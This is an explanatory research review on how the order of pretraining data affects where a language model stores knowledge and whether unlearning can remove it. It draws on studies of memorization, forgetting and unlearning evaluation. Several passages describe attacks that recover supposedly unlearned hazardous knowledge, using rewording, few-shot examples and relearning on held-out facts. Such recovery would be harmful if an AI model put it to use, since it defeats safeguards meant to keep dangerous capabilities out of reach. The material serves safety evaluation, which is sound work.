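# How the order of pretraining data affects where a language model stores knowledge and how easily it can be removed

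## What do data order, storage and removal mean in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Training sets these numbers by running a very large text collection through the network a little at a time. Data order is the sequence in which the network receives the text, as distinct from which examples there are and how often each one repeats. Developers mostly shuffle the examples, but they can choose a different order. The open questions are whether the order affects which parts of the network store a piece of knowledge, and whether it makes that knowledge easier or harder to remove afterwards.

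Developers may want to remove knowledge from a model because web text can teach it how to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and because that text contains private details about real people. They can leave such documents out of the training data (data filtering), but then they have to know before training which ones will cause problems. The alternative is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows what it learned from certain documents, without retraining it from scratch.

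### A pretraining run

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate models of its Olmo series, so its runs make a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters and a main training phase of 5.93 trillion tokens. Each batch holds about 4 million tokens, in roughly 500 sequences of 8,192, and produces one update, so the phase takes about 1.5 million updates.

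In each update the model assigns a probability to every token in the batch, given the tokens before it. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the correct tokens. The training software computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves the parameters a short way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

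Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, the size of the step. (Real optimizers add running averages of past gradients, which doesn't change the argument.)

Order can enter this formula through the gradient and the learning rate. The gradient depends on $\theta_t$ and therefore on every earlier batch, so a page about viral proteins may change different parameters in a network already trained on some biology than in one trained on none. The learning rate varies during training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, it rises for 2,000 steps to a peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and then falls to a tenth of that. All else equal, the same page changes the parameters about a tenth as much at the end as near the peak.

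Developers shuffle pretraining data by default. For the first models in the series, *OLMo* (2024) joined all documents end to end, cut the result into stretches of 2,048 tokens and shuffled the stretches. It used the same shuffle for every run and released enough for anyone to reconstruct each batch. Researchers can combine this information with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at one point in training, to work out what a model had seen and when. A thorough shuffle spreads every topic over the whole run, so a topic appears mainly early or late only by chance.

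Recent models depart from this because developers now train them in stages, each on a different dataset. After its main phase, Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens of curated text (midtraining) and then on long documents. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for other models. Qwen3 trained on 30 trillion general tokens and then on 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning. For SmolLM2, the share of web text fell from 90% in the first stage to 58% in the final, high-quality stage. A deliberate order like this is called a curriculum. Developers put the high-quality data last because, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes, the loss falls much faster while the learning rate is decaying than during the rest of training.

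Whether late placement helps depends on that decay, though. A final phase of high-quality data considerably improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's results on mathematics benchmarks, but not those of the 405-billion-parameter model. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) attributes the larger model's lack of improvement to the phase lasting only 40 million tokens, which is fewer than three updates at 16 million tokens per batch, with a learning rate already close to zero.

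Moving a document to the end of an ordinary training run also changes the learning rate at which the model sees it, so an apparent effect of order may really be an effect of step size. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides the clearest demonstration. In its experiment, a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text received 21 billion more tokens, a fixed share of them mathematics. In some runs all the mathematics came at the end; in others it started earlier, mixed with web text. The earlier mixture gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this extra training, but the ranking reversed when the rate stayed constant. The experiment used continued pretraining and measured how well the model learned the mathematics, not where the model stored it.

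### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The number of layers is the network's depth. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

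In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a small model with 254 million parameters. It has 16 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, with 32 attention heads per layer and 4,096 hidden units in each MLP. An MLP of this shape consists mainly of two 1,024 by 4,096 matrices, so the 16 MLPs together hold about 134 million parameters, a little over half the model's total.

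Much of the research on stored facts looks at the MLPs, for a reason that their formula suggests:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the layer adds the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ when that pattern occurs. Researchers therefore describe these matrices as key-value memories, but this does not mean they work like a lookup table that takes in "Paris" and returns "France".

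That picture is wrong because each input activates many hidden units, each of which also responds to many other inputs, and the right MLP gets the input it needs only through embeddings and attention heads. The picture fits longer material even less well. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorized paragraph is spread over many triggers that are entangled with the model's general language ability, rather than encoded at one point in the network.

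The particular neurons involved in a task can also change considerably from checkpoint to checkpoint while the broad mechanism stays the same, according to work reviewed in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Another study cited there found that the layers containing the attention heads most important for distinguishing word senses varied with the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's arbitrary choices. A difference in location between two models trained in different data orders is therefore weak evidence that order matters unless it exceeds the difference between two models that differ only in their seed.

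### Where a fact is

"Where does the model keep this?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement.

Where a fact is stored can mean the parameters that changed when the model learned it. This definition is nearly useless in ordinary training, because each update changes almost every parameter and later updates change them again. It becomes exact only when experimenters restrict which parameters each update can change. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did this with profiles of invented people, divided into six groups. During continued pretraining of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each group's documents could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible parameters. Researchers can therefore check a method against the known storage locations in those models.

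Where a fact is stored can also mean the parameters whose ablation (setting them to zero) makes the model lose the fact. But some parameters are needed for everything the model does. Zeroing the embedding table would remove any fact, but that wouldn't show that the fact was stored there. An ablation result therefore needs to include both the damage to the target fact and the damage to everything else. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), dropping neurons that standard methods had identified raised the loss on memorized sequences but also degraded the model, more so when the memorized text was natural prose.

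*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for each of these two meanings. In an injection test, researchers plant a text in a few known weights and check whether a localization method finds those weights. In a deletion test, they remove the neurons that a method has found and check whether this erases a text the model memorized on its own.

The last meaning concerns activations, the intermediate vectors that the network computes for one particular prompt, rather than parameters. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact off the activations at some layer. Or they can use causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings cuts that to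 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and records how far the right answer recovers:

$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

where $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation, $o$ the correct answer and $v$ the restored activation. A large recovery means that $v$ carries the information.

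Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will change the fact. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using an editing method that rewrites one MLP matrix. At the layer where developers usually apply the method, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Overwriting a fact isn't the same as deleting it, but the same caution applies to deletion. If an experiment showed that data order changes where tracing finds a fact, that would not be enough to show that it also changes which weights one would need to delete.

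### What counts as removal

Unlearning experiments use a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should be kept. The forget loss and the retain loss are the model's average prediction loss on each set. A good method raises the forget loss without changing the retain loss.

Three methods turn up again and again. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the parameters so that the forget loss goes up. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget-set answers less likely, but it measures them against the original model, so the push fades as they become improbable and the model falls apart more slowly. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the activations at a chosen layer toward random directions when the input resembles the forget set, and holds them near their old values on retain-set text. Many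 experimenters add a retain term to gradient ascent and minimize

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

with $\alpha$ setting how much they care about collateral damage. Without any such term, gradient ascent and NPO are local unlearning: they use only gradients computed on the forget set.

"Removed", like "where", can mean several things. In its weakest sense, it means that the model stops giving the answer. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, separate methods that aim to eliminate knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress its expression, but note that many methods of the first kind may in practice only suppress it. Suppressed knowledge can be easy to recover. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than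 tenfold. Training on unrelated data brought back almost all of that material.

A stricter standard requires that the knowledge be hard to regain. The relearning test fine-tunes the model after removal (trains it briefly on a small dataset) and measures how much data it needs before the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this test lacks a baseline. If the knowledge returns after a hundred examples, we can't tell whether it was hidden in the model or the examples taught it afresh. A method that only makes fine-tuning slower will also do well on this test without having removed anything.

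To get around this, they unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the others. Knowing the dates of four hundred other events does not reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, so a correct answer on the held-out facts must come from knowledge still in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, this attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy against every unlearning method they tried that left the rest of the model reasonably intact. This seems to me the right kind of test for hazardous knowledge, since the worry is an attacker who has the weights and some of the material.

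The strictest standard, retrain equivalence, requires the unlearned model to behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a small average squared distance between the two models' predictions on test data. Checking it requires training the second model, which would take about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The definition also assumes that only the contents of the training data matter, not their order. If order matters, each ordering of the remaining data produces a different retrained model, so there is no single model to compare against.

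Removal would not guarantee safety even if the resulting model perfectly matched one that never saw the dangerous documents. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless things it still knows, and a model that never saw the documents could do that too.

### The claims the idea depends on

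Developers can use data order to make hazardous knowledge removable only if the order changes where a model stores that knowledge, the location changes how easily it can be removed, and they can control the order without unacceptable drawbacks. The following sections test these three claims.

Of the three, the link from location to removability already has some evidence on both sides. The GPT-J result is evidence against it, and *LACUNA* is evidence for it, although the experimenters in *LACUNA* imposed the location themselves. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect targeting of the right parameters, the best ordinary unlearning method they tested scored 0.515 on email addresses. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, and it leaked the fewest addresses when the experimenters later tried to recover them. The two methods resisted recovery equally well for phone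 and licence numbers. Location therefore seems to help removal when it is sharp and known, but ordinary training meets neither condition.

Data order could also affect how easily knowledge can be removed without changing where it is stored. It could do this by changing how strongly the model learns the knowledge or how entangled it is, meaning how much structure it shares with knowledge worth keeping. Entangled knowledge may be harder to remove. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and used gradient routing, which lets labelled data update only chosen parameters, for a different fraction of each run. When the models had forgotten biology equally, the most entangled model had lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the least entangled models under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under a third.

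Developers can already control the order of training data in bulk, as they do in staged training, where a model trains on one dataset after another over trillions of tokens. Ordering data by hazard is harder because someone has to label the documents first, and the schedule that makes dangerous material easiest to remove may not produce the best model.

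## Does it matter when in pretraining a model reads something?

The order of the batches affects the final model because each gradient depends on the batches that came before it. Even with only two updates, swapping the batches can change the result. Order would make no difference if each batch made a fixed contribution, because training would add up to the same total either way.

### Swapping two updates

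Start a model at parameters $\theta_0$ and train it on batch A, then on batch B, with one step of plain gradient descent on each and the same learning rate $\eta$. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two gradients at $\theta_0$. The first step takes the parameters to $\theta_0 - \eta g_A$, so the second step uses the gradient of B's loss at that new point. A Taylor expansion gives its value there:

$$\nabla L_B(\theta_0 - \eta g_A) = g_B - \eta H_B g_A + O(\eta^2)$$

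$H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls $g_B$ the content term, since B would contribute it even if A had not come first. It calls $-\eta H_B g_A$ the entanglement term, since it arises only because one batch follows the other. The two steps together give

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3)$$

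and the opposite order gives the same expression with the letters exchanged. The parts proportional to $\eta$ are identical, so they cancel when we subtract the second result from the first. Apart from much smaller terms, in $\eta^3$ and beyond, the difference $\Delta$ between the two orders is

$$\Delta \approx \eta^2 H_B g_A - \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

Sweeney (2026) proves this in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* for small enough steps and smooth enough losses (three times differentiable, with Hessians that don't change abruptly).

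For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, A's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta - p)^2$, and B's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}b(\theta - q)^2$, so that $p$ is the best value for A and $q$ the best for B. The difference is then exactly $\eta^2 ab(q - p)$. In this simple case, gradient descent has a small bias toward the later batch, since the parameter ends up slightly closer to $q$ if B comes last than if A does. In a real network, though, the difference can point in any direction. It is zero if neither step changes the other batch's gradient, for example because the two batches depend on separate parameters.

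Swapping two neighbouring batches changes the weights by an amount that scales with $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At the peak learning rate of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, $\eta^2$ is about one ten-millionth, so one swap changes almost nothing. But exchanging a block of $k$ updates on one kind of text with a block of $k$ updates on another takes $k^2$ swaps of neighbours. If those swaps all push the weights in similar directions, the difference grows roughly as $(\eta k)^2$. In a shuffled run, they push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. So imposing a curriculum can change the final model much more than reshuffling the data can.

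Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give the lower loss on a third, then tested the prediction by training in both orders. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases for instruction tuning and 98.9% for preference tuning. With 20 steps on each, it was right in about 73% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate set of 1,020 trials on a Llama model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50. These experiments adapted models that had already finished pretraining, and most of them updated only 1–2% of the parameters. The formula explains why order affects the trained model, but it can't predict how large the effect will be after a million updates.

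### Step size, weight decay and overwriting

The derivation assumed a constant learning rate. If the first step uses $\eta_1$ and the second $\eta_2$, the first-order parts no longer cancel, and the difference between the two orders begins with

$$(\eta_1 - \eta_2)(g_B - g_A)$$

When the learning rate is falling, this term leaves the model better fitted to whichever batch came first, because that batch got the bigger step. The term is proportional to the learning rate, not to its square. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) adds that the running averages inside a real optimizer can produce a separate first-order effect.

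Weight decay works against early data. In AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, every step multiplies all the parameters by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The update made at step $i$ of a run of $T$ steps therefore enters the final parameters multiplied by

$$\eta_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

The first factor is the step size when the model saw the batch, and the product is the shrinkage since then.

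Early data is also more exposed to overwriting, because later batches change the same parameters. An update that helped with some text when it was made may also stop helping once the rest of the network has changed. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* measures these effects together by running a finished model over its own shuffled training batches and plotting the loss on each batch against when the model saw it. The loss on early batches is about the same as on text the model has never seen, and the lowest point comes later, whereas equal retention would give a flat curve. The formula above didn't fully predict the curves, so the researchers had to add a factor that discounts early updates further. They attribute this extra discount to the network continuing to change.

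The low point of the curve can come before the end of training. In one test, the researchers trained ten models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each and placed the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The models learned code best when the code-rich text came shortly before that drop rather than last. This fits the reversal that *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found with mathematics. In all 19 of that paper's sweeps, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics (or, in one variation, code) started appearing and lowering it only near the end.

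Changing a document's position in the run therefore changes several things at once. Moving it earlier usually gives it a bigger step, but also more decay, more overwriting and a less trained network to act on. An experiment that compares only final models measures just the combined effect of these changes.

### Passages inserted in one part of the run

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models to study memorization under controlled conditions. The main set has eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Half of them also received inserted material: passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens,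 or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

Random assignment matters here because some texts are easier to memorize than others. In an ordinary corpus, a model may remember a passage well because it is a common phrase or very predictable. In Hubble, the texts that appeared 256 times differ in these ways only by chance from those that never appeared.

The researchers trained six more models to test timing. Each has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, with the insertions appearing only during one half or one quarter of the run. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the inserted passages, whether it preferred the original wording of a sentence to a paraphrase, and whether it could complete a biography.

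The model that received the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The one that received them only in the last quarter had memorized more than the ordinary model, which saw the same texts spread over the whole run. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates show that memorization of Wikipedia passages and paraphrases inserted 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then decayed. The same pattern appeared in all four runs that confined the insertions to one quarter of training.

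Step size can't explain this result, since it works in the opposite direction. Hubble's learning rate rises to $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that, so the average rate in the first quarter was about six times the average in the last. Yet the model retained the late passages better. Weight decay explains part of the result. If it works as in AdamW, an update from the first quarter would still have between about 35% and 53% of its original size at the end of the run. Since that much remains, overwriting probably caused much of the rest of the forgetting.

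The remaining confound is density, because fitting all the repetitions into a quarter of the run places them four times as densely. This could help explain why the last-quarter model memorized more than the ordinary one, but not why it memorized more than the first-quarter model, which had the same density. Each window also had only one model, so small differences between neighbouring quarters may not be meaningful.

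Results from the main models also support the overwriting explanation. With the same insertions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The larger corpus put more unrelated text between repetitions. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training.

That second piece of advice conflicts with an older recommendation. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found that examples memorized early in training were more likely to stay memorized, and tentatively suggested putting sensitive data in the middle. The two findings can both be true, because they are about different sets of texts. Examples that a model has memorized early on are a selected group, perhaps the easy or frequent ones, and such texts might stay memorized wherever they appeared.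 Hubble compares whole groups of texts assigned to different times, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing an order. (The next section returns to early memorization, in the Pythia models.)

A better reason to be careful about putting hazardous text early and relying on later training to erase it is that a model may retain traces of text it no longer reproduces. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text containing real email addresses, each of which appeared once. Some addresses that the model did not produce soon after training on them became extractable later, when it trained on other text. This delayed memorization made up as much as a third of all memorization in their experiments. When they retrained the model without the later passages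 that overlapped with the names in those addresses, only 10 of the 177 addresses that had become extractable late did so again.

This was fine-tuning, with small batches and short strings, so the fraction may not carry over to pretraining. But the result suggests that later text on a similar subject can strengthen a model's memory of an early text enough that the model outputs it again. That is a realistic worry for hazardous knowledge, since an ordinary corpus contains plenty of harmless biology and chemistry. A section below covers the separate case of mixing data in early and deliberately reintroducing it later.

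### How a flat result hid forgetting

Hubble shows the shape of the curve, and a later experiment on OLMo 2 1B quantifies it and shows how easily comparing final models can mislead. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last stage of that model's pretraining, a midtraining phase of 50 billion tokens that follows 4 trillion tokens of general text. The stage has 23,852 updates, over which the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

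The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, matched for source, length and difficulty. They randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. Each inserted document replaced a piece of the original data, and everything else stayed in place. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained on the original sequence, so the researchers had a control model whose training data differed only where documents had been inserted.

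The measure of memory is how much more probability the altered model gives the inserted document than its twin does, minus the same difference for the document the coin flip left out. Both differences are natural logarithms of probability ratios, measured in nats per token. Among 4,832 pairs in which neither document had appeared in earlier training, one reading raised the likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token, or about 2.2% more probability for each correct token. The likelihood rose more for the inserted document than for the other one in 85.4% of pairs. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of readings, reaching 0.7258 nats per token after 32, which is about twice the probability for each token.

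At the end of training, it hardly seemed to matter when the model had read a document. Over the first 90% of the run, reading a document 1,000 updates later raised its final effect by only 0.00036 nats per token. A document read at update 2,000 was about as detectable as one read at update 20,000. On the face of it, the model seems to have forgotten nothing over 45 billion tokens of further training.

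The intermediate checkpoints show that this interpretation is wrong. The researchers aligned every document by when the model read it. The effect was zero before the model read the document, jumped immediately afterwards and then decayed. For documents read before update 4,000, the peak averaged 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of it remained at the end. For documents read after update 20,000, the peak averaged 0.0217, and 82% remained. Multiplying each peak by the share that remained gives about 0.018 in both cases.

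So the model had learned a lot from the early documents but forgotten most of it, and had retained most of the little it learned from the late ones. Recency helped it retain the late documents, but it had read them at a low learning rate, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Recency and a low learning rate always occur together in a comparison of final models, so no amount of data from the last checkpoint could separate their effects.

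After a reading, 68% of the peak remained at 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% at 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% at 12,000 to 16,000. These shares are probably all too high, because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after a reading and the true peak was higher than the measured one. Both models read identical text after each insertion, so the decline wasn't caused by the twin catching up.

The peaks may not depend on the learning rate alone. If the placements were spread evenly, the learning rate was roughly ten times as high for the early group as for the late group, but the measured peak was only about four times as high. Part of this gap may come from the delay before the first checkpoint, which would lower the measured early peaks more than the late ones. Position in the data mixture also changed along with the learning rate, and Banaei and colleagues can't separate their effects.

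They warn that the cancellation is specific to this schedule, and Hubble's results support this. Hubble's learning rate stopped at a tenth of its peak instead of falling to zero, so late passages could still change the weights by a reasonable amount. Its first-quarter passages were also followed by at least 36,000 further updates, more than in the whole OLMo 2 stage, and its network had started from random weights. It is therefore not surprising that timing visibly affected Hubble's final models but had almost no effect on the final OLMo 2 model, even though both forgot.

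The same experiment also isolated the effect of order. It included a second model released by the Allen Institute for AI, trained on the same midtraining data in a different random order. On documents that neither model had read in this stage, the two differed by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. That is small next to the 0.0221 from a single reading. Consistent with the argument about cancelling swaps, the choice of shuffle makes little difference to how well the model predicts such text on average.

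The researchers put both models through the official post-training recipe, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, and 89% of the effect of reading a document survived. The amount each later update erases therefore varies, depending largely on the type of training and the size of its steps.

The altered model also improved on scientific papers it had never read. Its loss on them was 0.0421 nats per token lower than the twin's, because it had read so many other scientific papers. That is a larger improvement than the 0.0232 a paper gained from being in the training data itself. The improvement shared across scientific papers matters more to a developer who wants to remove a field of knowledge rather than a particular document, and the 21% and 82% figures don't measure how much of it survives.

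### Reading the web in chronological order

The likelihood of individual passages measures only a narrow kind of memory. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) looked at facts instead, and at a much larger scale. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The model read the snapshots in order from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens from each year. They compared it with a model of the same design and training length that read shuffled snapshots.

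This experiment is especially useful because the model took steps of the same size on text from 2019 and text from 2023. The learning rate stayed constant and fell only in the last 30,000 of 600,000 updates. To compare the years fairly, the researchers ran a separate branch for each year's checkpoint, with its own final decay.

The models answered a new set of multiple-choice questions about 7,167 facts that change over time, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. Most of the wrong options were correct for other years, so a model can't do well just by knowing which people are connected to a team.

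Every chronological checkpoint did best on questions about the year just before its training data ended. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance (roughly 25%) on 2024, although its data ran through 2024. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts have had more time to be repeated across the web, so a shuffled corpus contains more copies of them. The final chronological model scored 38.6% on questions about 2024 and 32.4% on questions about 2020. On general language benchmarks, it trailed the shuffled model for the first half of training but matched it by the end.

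So chronological order shifted the model's factual knowledge toward what it read late in the run, with no obvious loss of general ability. The model did worse on older facts, but a difference of about six points is much milder than Hubble's complete loss of early passages. One likely reason is that the model kept seeing many old facts in newer data. A page from 2018 may still be online in 2024, and articles written in 2024 mention events of 2018.

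The comparison is flawed because the two models differ in content as well as order. The shuffled model was trained on snapshots from 2020 to 2024, and the chronological model on snapshots from 2018 to 2025, so the chronological model may have learned about 2024 from the 2025 pages. Its 2024 checkpoint, which predates those pages, also did best on the year before its data ended, while the shuffled model was already declining on that year. Order therefore probably accounts for a good part of the result, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much.

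It is also unclear whether the model forgot the older facts or just became more likely to answer with newer ones. If a team had one coach in 2020 and another in 2024, a wrong answer about 2020 could mean that the model no longer stores the old name, or that it still does but scores the new one higher. The test can't distinguish these cases, though the difference would matter to anyone trying to remove the old name permanently.

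The researchers tried to recover the older facts in two ways. First, they trained on equal parts filtered 2020 pages and new 2025 pages for the last 30,000 updates. This slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy on older years, but accuracy on 2021 to 2025 fell. Second, they averaged the weights of the yearly checkpoints. A plain average of all eight scored 29.7% on 2018, compared with 34.1% for the final model alone, and also did worse on every other year. Earlier checkpoints evidently held their knowledge in a form that did not survive averaging, but we can't tell from this result which parameters had changed.

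The same gap runs through all of these studies, since they measure how strongly a model remembers something and not where it stores it. The two-step expansion shows why the first can't stand in for the second. To leading order, Sweeney's formula for the effect of swapping A and B on the loss for some other text E is

$$\eta^2 \, g_E \cdot \left( H_B g_A - H_A g_B \right)$$

The bracket has one entry for every parameter in the model, and the dot product reduces them to one number. Two data orders could move weights in different layers and still give the same loss on E. If a document has lost 79% of its effect, that effect may have faded evenly throughout the network, or later text may have removed it from some layers and left it intact in others. Experimenters have to change or delete parameters directly to find out which happened.

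## Where does memorized text settle in the network, and does deleting those parameters remove it?

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated which layers a model uses to remember a passage. They measured each layer's contribution to changes in the loss, then deleted the parameters that had contributed most. They used Pythia, a family of models whose pretraining data and checkpoints are public. The models were trained on a shuffled corpus, so the experiment shows where memorized text settles in an ordinary run but doesn't compare different data orders.

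### Splitting a change in loss by text and by layer

When an update moves the parameters, the loss on a passage $x$ changes by the gradient of that loss times the movement. This is exact if one averages the gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. Call that average $\Phi(x)$. The movement is itself a sum. Each text $z$ in the batch adds a piece $u_z$, and weight decay and the optimizer's running average of past gradients add pieces too. Training subtracts these pieces from the parameters, so the contribution of $z$ to the change in loss on $x$ is

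$$I_z(x) = -\Phi(x) \cdot u_z = -\,\|\Phi(x)\|\;\|u_z\|\;\cos(\Phi(x), u_z)$$

A negative contribution means that training on $z$ made $x$ easier to predict.

The sensitivity, $\|\Phi(x)\|$, is how strongly the loss on $x$ changes when the parameters move. The update size, $\|u_z\|$, is how far $z$ moves them. The cosine, or alignment, is how closely that movement matches the direction that lowers the loss on $x$ fastest. An alignment of 1 lowers the loss as much as possible for an update of that size, 0 has no effect, and a negative value makes $x$ harder to predict.

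The dot product has one term per parameter, so the researchers could sum each layer's terms separately. In a toy network with two layers of one parameter each, where $\Phi(x) = (3, 1)$ and $u_z = (0.02, -0.01)$, the first layer contributes $-0.06$ and the second $+0.01$. The small harm done in the second layer can't be seen from the total of $-0.05$ alone.

Eichin and colleagues did not have every step of Pythia's training, so they simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints. They built a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, which almost none of the checkpoints had been trained on, and inserted the passages under study. They left out the running average of past gradients and used 256 other sequences to estimate the typical size of each parameter's gradient, which the optimizer uses to scale its steps. The results therefore describe the effect a passage would have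 if the model were trained on it at that checkpoint, not the effect it had where it actually occurred in training.

The experiments covered six models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used 128 passages of 64 tokens for each model, in four groups of 32 passages. The fully trained model had memorized two of the groups, meaning that it produces the last 32 tokens of each passage exactly when given the first 32. Of these two groups, "recited" passages appear more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" passages appear at most five times. The two control groups have the same split by repetition, but the fully trained model can't complete their passages. The figures below are for the 1-billion-parameter model unless stated otherwise.

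### Early learning and repeated repair

The average loss on memorized passages diverged from that on the controls by step 256 for recited passages and by step 1,000 for recollected ones. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, nearly twice the share in the controls. Exact recall of whole passages came later, because it requires every token to be right.

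Memorization can't explain most of that early gap for recollected passages. A passage with five copies in a shuffled corpus has only about a one in twenty chance of having appeared by step 1,000. These passages were probably easier to predict from the start, or had near-copies that counting exact copies would miss.

The researchers also picked only passages that the finished model could recite, which leaves out text that it learned early and then forgot. So finding early learning among these passages doesn't mean that the model tends to retain text it read early.

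The clearest difference between memorized passages and controls was in self-alignment, the alignment between a passage and the update it causes. In plain gradient descent with a tiny step, this would always be 1. AdamW lowers it by dividing each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, which turns the update away from the gradient. Through most of training, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, around 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. Training on a recited passage therefore moves the model in an unusually useful direction for that passage, although recited passages also caused the smallest updates.

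Other training text has the opposite effect on recited passages. Its alignment with them was negative from about step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, while its alignment with recollected passages and controls stayed near zero. Weight decay also damaged memorization of the recited passages. Both kinds of damage were concentrated in the lower layers, and the damage from other text was mostly in the lowest four.

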